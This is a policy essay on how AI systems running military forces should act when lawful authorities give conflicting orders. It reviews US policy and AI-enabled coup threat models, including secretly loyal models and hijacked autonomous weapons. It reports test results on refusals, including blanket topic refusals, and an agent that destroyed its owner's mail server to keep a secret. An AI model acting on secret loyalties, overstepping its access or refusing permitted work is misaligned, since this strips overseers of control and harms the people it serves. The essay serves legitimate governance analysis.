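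Steerability also changes the relationship that agency theory describes. A president cannot remove a general's wish to do something else, so must watch the general and threaten punishment. Whoever sets the objectives of a fully steerable system can remove any competing objective. Such a system would not inflate a troop estimate or stall a withdrawal. It would also lack the reluctance of the soldiers in Seoul, whose passivity helped the National Assembly vote in time, according to South Korea's Constitutional Court.

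The memorandum holds people accountable for how they use the system and does not give the system a duty to refuse. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" at every level for meeting certain obligations. On a close reading, these are the ones in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and constitutional protections. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, more broadly, that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

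This kind of responsibility gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it does not settle which authority they should follow. Suppose an AI system had been scheduling the military police in Portland on 4 October 2025, when a judge barred their deployment. The nine soldiers actually stayed for hours. The system could have recalled them within seconds, but only if someone with authority over it had entered the judge's order as an instruction. Otherwise it would have kept issuing shifts, and the officials bound by the order would have had to explain why.

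### No switch for the manufacturer

The memorandum is much more definite about the companies that supply AI. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many see this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

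A good argument for denying companies an off switch is that nobody elected them, and a supplier that disabled a system during a battle would be intervening with even less authority than James Schlesinger had in 1974. But the clause also removes one obstacle to unlawful use by the government. Any check would then have to come from people inside the chain of command, from the courts or from Congress.

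The clause is less clear about refusals that a company builds into a model before delivery. If a model will not help plan an attack on shipwrecked sailors, its maker has arguably "prevented" a use, but every soldier must also refuse to take part in such an attack. The requirement that AI operate within the law suggests that such a refusal is allowed. A refusal to help with a disputed deployment would be harder to defend, because US military law gives soldiers no general right to refuse disputed orders either.

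### Congress and "applicable law"

Congress does not appear in the memorandum, and the White House fact sheet describes a chain of command running from the American people "through their elected President to the warfighter". This is a nearly correct account of who gives orders, but Congress controls the forces through statutes and budgets, which an AI system that recognised only orders would miss.

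Two standard clauses at the end of the memorandum partly fill the gap by requiring agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and only as far as appropriations allow. A statute therefore outranks the memorandum, and Congress can refuse to pay for a system. A valid court order likewise binds the officials it covers. The June 2026 votes against the Iran war would not override the memorandum, because they did not have the force of law.

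These clauses govern officials. The memorandum requires the systems themselves to operate in accordance with "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance", but it doesn't rank the three. In Little's case, the covering letter went further than the act of Congress. An engineer who gave both texts to a ship-tracking system would have to specify that the act prevailed, or the system might well follow the letter, which was written for the captains who had to carry it out. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a governor who believed that a system was following the wrong commander would have to sue under some other law.

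### The directive due in September

Detailed rules were supposed to come in the new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the original in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has never been clearly defined. The requirement also does not ensure that the person exercising judgment has the right to command.

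Trump's memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, so the new version was due on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. It may have issued one without announcing it, and the memorandum orders a classified annex, so some rules about authority could already exist in secret.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried update could weaken testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He requested answers by 26 June to six questions about friendly fire, adversaries who might provoke accidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases, the balance between speed and protection against manipulation, the safety of civilians in host countries, briefings for allies, and the staff assigned to reduce civilian harm.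 These are sensible questions about whether a weapon does what its operator intends, but Gallego did not ask what it should do when two authorities disagree.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. However, officials told a congressional watchdog that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

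Congress does at least require the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 for a weapon, and to give the reason and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Trump's memorandum also has a 30-day reporting rule for agencies that want to keep a supplier they would otherwise have to drop, but those reports go to two of the president's assistants.

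### What Congress considered in 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June. The draft would write the standard of human judgment into law and define part of it. Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would help investigators after a mistaken strike. But disputes over obedience more often depend on who gave an order and how it was worded, as with General Milley's meeting and Colonel Cho's call to the soldiers at the bridge. The draft does not clearly require systems to record those details.

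An amendment to the House committee's bill would extend the rules to software that does the work of staff officers. It covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including operational planning and target development, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. This would matter more for obedience than another rule about drones, because a planning system can shape an order before any commander sees it.

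*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December. The June provisions were proposals, which negotiators often change or drop.

### Human decisions over nuclear weapons

Congress had already adopted a policy in the defense act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that a message from a command authority is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

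The Senate draft of June 2026 would go further in one respect, by prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". But in the US system the president makes that decision, so a machine that verified the president's code and sent the launch message would arguably not be making it. Such a machine could still replace the officers at the command center whom Milley met in January 2021. The 2025 policy addresses this danger more directly because it covers carrying out the decision. However, it requires human action rather than human judgment, and an officer who simply turned a key when prompted by a screen would meet that requirement.

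The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Under the committee's draft, a president could still make the final decision from a list of options that AI had prepared.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and other robotic systems at Quantico on 30 September 2026. Autonomous Warfare Command would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its four-star commander, like the other combatant commanders, would normally rank directly below the defense secretary in the chain of command. Each service will create a component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

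The command does not yet exist. A team called Project Agincourt, which reports directly to Hegseth, is preparing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October.

The new command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and adapt them quickly. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and training that the Army or Navy has. One Senate staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the committee's version would eventually hand the preparation of unmanned forces to the services, and another said that the command would have only limited powers to buy equipment. But the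 Senate draft also gives the command a role in operations. If it keeps that role, a drone unit in the Middle East could receive conflicting instructions from the regional commander and the head of the new command. The secretary could easily settle the conflict, since both would answer to him.

Centralisation could matter more in a constitutional crisis. If one headquarters controlled the software and permissions for every service's drones, anyone trying to use them unlawfully would need far fewer officers to cooperate than Boris Yeltsin needed in October 1993. The General Staff telephoned commanders across Russia before it supported him. Nothing published about the command shows that it will hold such permissions, but Congress could ask whether it will before approving the command.

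Vincent reports that the new command needs authorisation by statute. In 2018 Trump ordered the creation of the combatant command for space on his own authority, so the new command probably needs legislation mainly for its special powers. Under the November memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could therefore build much of the command before Congress voted on it, although he would still need Congress to fund it.

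## Proposals for AI-run forces that receive conflicting orders

In October 1993 Boris Yeltsin could not attack the Russian parliament until the General Staff agreed to back him and an army captain climbed into the gunner's seat of a tank. In an AI-run force, where AI systems would plan, relay and carry out most orders, a leader might need almost nobody's agreement.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. It starts from the fact that even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers who could refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could replace those people and were loyal to one person would remove this check. The argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems that existed when the report was published, and most of its military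 part assumes that armed forces have widely adopted fully autonomous weapons.

The simplest route to a coup involves AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a government to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander in chief. The developers also train them to follow the law, but nobody decides whether the law or the commander comes first when they conflict. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders. This can happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the government bought them. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 leaves a similar gap, because it tells military AI to follow laws, policies and guidance without ranking them.

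The loyalty could also be secret. A company executive could have AI systems train the next generation to serve the executive, and each generation could pass this loyalty on until it reached weapons that had cleared every security test. The third danger is that a few people get exclusive access to the most capable AI. Officials with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over the army's autonomous weapons, and a company could secretly design and build its own weapons.

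### Ten people and ten copies

An example with invented figures illustrates how relying on many people can make an unlawful order less likely to succeed. Suppose the order needs ten people to carry it out, and each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, and the copies also comply with probability 0.9 but always respond alike, the order succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the same as with a single copy.

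The difference is this large only because the order requires every unit to take part. As Forethought notes, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If a plotter needs any three of ten units, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining, the plotter gets enough units about 7 per cent of the time when they decide independently and 10 per cent of the time when they are identical copies. Real officers are also less independent than the example assumes. The Russian General Staff telephoned regional commanders before it chose a side, so each commander's answer could influence the others' decisions.

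Copies of the same model can also all wrongly refuse a lawful order. If ten officers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an order to repel an invasion, all ten would refuse once in ten billion times. Ten copies with the same error rate would all refuse once in ten times. A president can replace one reluctant general, as Andrew Johnson replaced Philip Sheridan, but could hardly replace the model that runs an army while the enemy is advancing.

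Using two unrelated models, with five copies of each, would help with both problems. The unlawful order would succeed 81 per cent of the time, and the whole force would wrongly refuse a lawful one only 1 per cent of the time. This is one reason to buy military AI from several suppliers, which Forethought recommends mainly as protection against secret loyalties. The benefit disappears if the suppliers all build on the same company's AI.

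One report recommends that many independent parties test military AI in a wide range of scenarios before armies deploy it, and that no single person control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. One way to limit control is to keep the present hierarchy and put junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general can move a large force only through them. Another is to let a large force act together but require several officials to approve its orders, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones.

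Davidson and his co-authors also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any human insurrection to human soldiers. They want the weapons to have a human-controlled off-switch that works even if the AI malfunctions. But whoever held that switch could disarm the country, so it would need as much protection as the weapons. They do not settle what a system should do in a constitutional crisis when "different authorities disagree about what's legal".

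### AI that refuses to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. It contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever this benefits its principal. A henchman may still obey many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched.

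They worry that an executive served by AI henchmen would escape much of the law's restraint, because the law restrains governments largely through the threat of legal action against the people who work for them. In their example, a prison warden fabricates a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner goes blind. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue the system, because it is not a legal person, and may not be able to sue the state either.

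Under *Trump v. United States*, a president may be immune from prosecution for giving a criminal order, but the soldier who carries it out is not. If software carries out the order instead, the threat of prosecution may deter nobody. Human operators would still be liable for what they knowingly did, but an AI-run force would have fewer of them.

An AI workforce could weaken other restraints. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that AI workers would not leak scandals to the press unless someone designed them to, and that they could finish an operation before a judge could stop it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, expects AI to act as the president's "cognitive proxy", applying the president's preferences to decisions that officials now make for themselves.

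The democratic argument for this is that voters elect the president and not the officials, and in Peter Feaver's terms an army of such systems would never shirk. Law-following AI is meant to keep that advantage while restoring refusal where the law requires it. But the proposal is stricter than military law. A soldier must refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, whereas a law-following system would refuse any action it believed would break one of the laws its designers had told it to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that it should avoid all legal risk, and they leave open how much to allow.

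They also assume, for simplicity, that each agent has a single human principal, though they acknowledge that having several may be more likely in practice. A system with two principals has to use the law to decide whom it serves as well as what it may do for them.

### How models have behaved in tests

Language models usually refuse plainly criminal military requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best refused over 98 per cent. According to the article, these refusals may not hold up over a long exchange, or when a model acts with little supervision.

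Refusing such requests is also easier than judging actions whose legality is unclear. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that real conflicts include many such actions, and therefore examines the sequence of actions that models choose in a simulated conflict. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found that all of them sometimes broke the law of war. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. A model's refusal rate was a poor predictor of whether it followed the law when it did take part. The commercial models refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, which looks more like a filter for sensitive topics than a legal judgment.

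*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to questions of authority. It asked 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, to help users gain power or take it from others. The models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. The refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. This increase is reassuring, but the models still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. The requests did not specify any illegal means, so some of this help may have been harmless.

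The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. If military models behaved the same way, they could be more likely to refuse an order simply because another AI system had passed it on.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models consider if a rule deserves obedience. They wrote 1,290 cases in which a user wanted help to evade a rule. In some, the authority behind the rule had seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction, and twelve of these concerned a military command. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4 per cent of requests to evade rules that did not deserve obedience, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule.

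The two experiments used different models and prompts, so comparing them is risky. But they suggest that models may be more willing to help someone take power than to help someone escape a rule made by a usurper. In Moscow in 1993, a model with both tendencies might have kept enforcing the decrees of a president whose powers had lapsed.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a small case of divided loyalty. An AI agent had to obey its owner but was also keeping a secret for someone else. It could have asked that person to change a password. Instead it destroyed its own mail server, apparently without realizing that its owner would lose the use of it too. A headquarters system that protected a secret this way could cut off communication with its own troops.

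None of these experiments gives a model conflicting orders from two civilian authorities that both have a legal claim to direct it. Researchers could easily build such a test from past cases. For example, they could give a model the 1799 act of Congress and the navy secretary's letter to Captain George Little, ask it which ships to seize, and then repeat the question with the documents in reverse order or the letter marked as urgent. If the answer changed, the model would be responding to how the orders were presented rather than to the law.

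### Five rules applied to three cases

A designer can choose from at least five rules. The table shows what each would probably have produced if an AI system had replaced Captain Little in 1799, the Russian General Staff in 1993 and the South Korean commanders in December 2024.

| Rule | Little, 1799 | Moscow, 1993 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the designated commander | Seizes the *Flying Fish* | Follows Yeltsin | Removes the lawmakers |
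| Obey the law as the model reads it | Probably lets the ship go | Probably follows Rutskoi | Refuses to enter the Assembly |
| Hold still and refer to people | Loses the ship while waiting | Stays in barracks | Stays in barracks, if it detects a dispute |
| Obey a named court | Seizes the ship, since no court has ruled | Rejects Yeltsin's decree | Obeys Yoon that night |
| Require two bodies' consent | Lets the ship go | Stays in barracks | Stays out of the Assembly |

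### The commander or the law

Obeying the designated commander is the most predictable rule, and an enemy would find it hard to talk such a force out of fighting. The rule also favours whoever already holds office, and it would have given the worst result in Seoul, because Yoon Suk Yeol was commander in chief before and after the National Assembly voted. A system following this rule would have had no reason to hold up the helicopters or to ask General Lee to reconsider.

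It also makes the record of who is commander extremely valuable. In Moscow the Defense Ministry would have kept that record, so the force would have followed Yeltsin. But if one official had accepted parliament's vote and entered Alexander Rutskoi's name, the whole army might have changed sides at once. A plotter would only need to take control of the record, or of the account of the person it names.

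A system that obeyed its own reading of the law would side with whichever authority the text better supported. It would probably have released the *Flying Fish*, because the act of Congress covered only ships going to French ports. But Chief Justice Marshall admitted that the navy's reading served the act's purpose better, so a system trained to interpret laws by their purpose might have seized the ship. In Moscow, the constitution stripped a president of his powers if he used them to dissolve parliament, so the system would probably have obeyed Rutskoi. He had the stronger legal position, but an army fighting for parliament could have killed as many people as the one that fought for Yeltsin.

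O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a model's own reading of the law may be "radically unorthodox", and consider having it predict what a court would decide instead. The prediction would have to exclude some factors that affect verdicts, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon. It would also be of little use on questions that courts never rule on, including many about war.

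In the United States, the president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* describes more than 20,000 lawyers advising officials there, all under the president. If a model had to accept the president's interpretation, requiring it to obey the law would amount to requiring it to obey the president. If the model could reject that interpretation, Congress would have to show that it may give software a power to refuse orders that it has not clearly given generals.

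Even a model that reads the law well can be deceived about the facts. Lee told Colonel Cho that the call-out in Seoul was an exercise, and a system that believed this would have assembled the troops. It should still have refused the later order to drag out lawmakers, which no exercise could justify. Leaders could also use other AI systems to test thousands of legal justifications on a private copy of the model until one worked. They could do this without anyone noticing, whereas a human officer, who hears one argument at a time, might become suspicious.

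### Waiting for people

Under the third rule, a system that detected a dispute about authority would do nothing new until people resolved it. This would have been close to ideal in Seoul, where each minute of delay helped the lawmakers assemble. It also matches what most Russian officers wanted in September 1993.

But holding still favours whichever side has other means of force. In Moscow, Yeltsin controlled the police who sealed off parliament, so the army's inaction suited him for nearly two weeks. On the night of 3 October, continued inaction would have helped parliament's supporters, who were attacking the television centre.

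The rule's effect also depends on whom the system consults. If the system had referred the order in Seoul up the chain of command, the question would have reached the defence minister, who was giving the same order. At sea in 1799, waiting for the navy secretary's answer would have let the *Flying Fish* escape, so the rule would have had the same effect as a refusal.

The most dangerous weakness is that someone could stage a dispute to stop a country from defending itself. Suppose a foreign power is about to invade and has bribed a vice-president. An hour before the attack, the vice-president announces that the president is incapacitated and orders all forces to stand down. The president denies it. A system that waits whenever two officials claim the same command would stop moving troops just as the invasion begins. Lawfare's open research questions include the danger that an adversary could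 exploit fixed limits in military AI.

The designers could exempt defence against a foreign attack, and could recognise a dispute only when a specified body, such as a legislature or a supreme court, declared one. Both changes would help against the bribed vice-president. But the exemption would give a leader a reason to manufacture a foreign threat, as South Korean prosecutors accused Yoon of trying to do by sending drones over Pyongyang.

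### A court or a second key

A rule to obey a named court would have worked well for the National Guard in 2025, when judges ruled within days and the difficulty was getting their orders to the soldiers. Lawfare asks whether designers could make government AI comply with court orders automatically.

The rule gives much less guidance when no court has decided the matter. Little's case reached a judge only after he had seized the ship, and South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months after the troops had withdrawn. The system would need another rule to follow until a court decides, and in both cases a rule of obeying the commander would have led to the unlawful act.

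In Moscow the court did rule in time, and the system would have treated Yeltsin's decree as unlawful. The judges had found grounds for removing him, but parliament declared Rutskoi president, so the system would still have had to decide whether the court's finding was enough to remove Yeltsin. Yeltsin suspended the court within days of the assault. If the army had obeyed the court automatically, he would have had a strong reason to suspend it, or detain the judges, before issuing the decree.

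Automatic compliance would also make individual judges very powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge changing how every law-following system in the country reads a statute. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. That would stop litigants from choosing a sympathetic judge, but a panel would be slower than a single judge. It would be safer to let courts stop domestic operations than start them, since a forged or mistaken order to stop would usually do less harm.

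The fifth rule requires two separately chosen bodies to consent to certain uses of force. It would have limited Captain Little to seizing ships sailing to French ports, which both Congress and the president had approved. In Seoul, troops would have needed the Assembly's agreement to enter it, as the law now requires. Shaposhnikov's rule of 1991 required both the president and the Supreme Soviet to approve troop movements. In Moscow, an AI system that enforced that rule would have kept the army from helping either side, even after the shooting started.

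Suppose, again with invented figures, that each body would approve 10 per cent of improper requests and 90 per cent of proper ones, and that they decide independently. Both would approve 1 per cent of the improper requests and 81 per cent of the proper ones. Requiring the second body's approval stops nine-tenths of the improper requests that the first would have approved, but it also raises the share of proper requests that fail from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. That trade-off is worthwhile for sending troops into a legislature but not for shooting down an incoming missile.

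A rule requiring two bodies to consent favours whoever is content with inaction, and either body could demand concessions in return for its consent. A leader could also get around the rule by gaining control of the second body. Requiring the defense secretary's consent would add little in the United States, because the president can dismiss the secretary. Approval by "several officials", which Forethought suggests, would be a check only if no single person could replace them all.

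### Who may change the rule

A rule for handling conflicting orders offers little protection if a leader can rewrite it. If Yoon had been able to update the Capital Defense Command's software before his television address, he could have replaced whatever rule its designers had chosen.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) finds that the real limits on the military's use of Anthropic's model Claude were contractual, and that the Pentagon wanted access for "any lawful purpose". Claude reportedly went on processing targets in the war with Iran even after a government-wide ban, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. Neither Anthropic nor the government would be reliable at enforcing a rule about whose orders an AI-run force must obey, since Anthropic could not keep its limits in place once the Pentagon rejected them and the government could not immediately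 carry out its own ban.

Forethought notes that laws are harder to adopt and to abandon than company policies. A statute would at least require a president to persuade Congress before changing the rule. But a future Congress could rewrite the rule to favour itself, as Congress did in 1867 when it required all military orders to go through General Grant. Requiring both branches to consent to any change is probably safest, even if the rule itself allows one branch to give orders alone.

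The law would also need a way to detect secret changes to the model. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model after training, a short code calculated from its internal values that changes if anyone alters them, and storing it in several safe places. If Congress and a court each held a copy of the fingerprint, their inspectors could check that the army was using the model they had approved. Auditors would have to look for secret loyalties before the model was approved, since a matching fingerprint would not rule them out. The instructions and the register of commanders that the model consults would need separate checks because the fingerprint would not cover them.

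Urgent repairs are the hardest case, because commanders could not wait for Congress to debate a correction if a model began refusing lawful orders in the middle of a war. A law could let the president approve a temporary change that expires after, say, two weeks, provided that Congress immediately receives the full text. The president should not be able to renew the change alone, the way the Pentagon kept extending the California National Guard's call-up in 2025.
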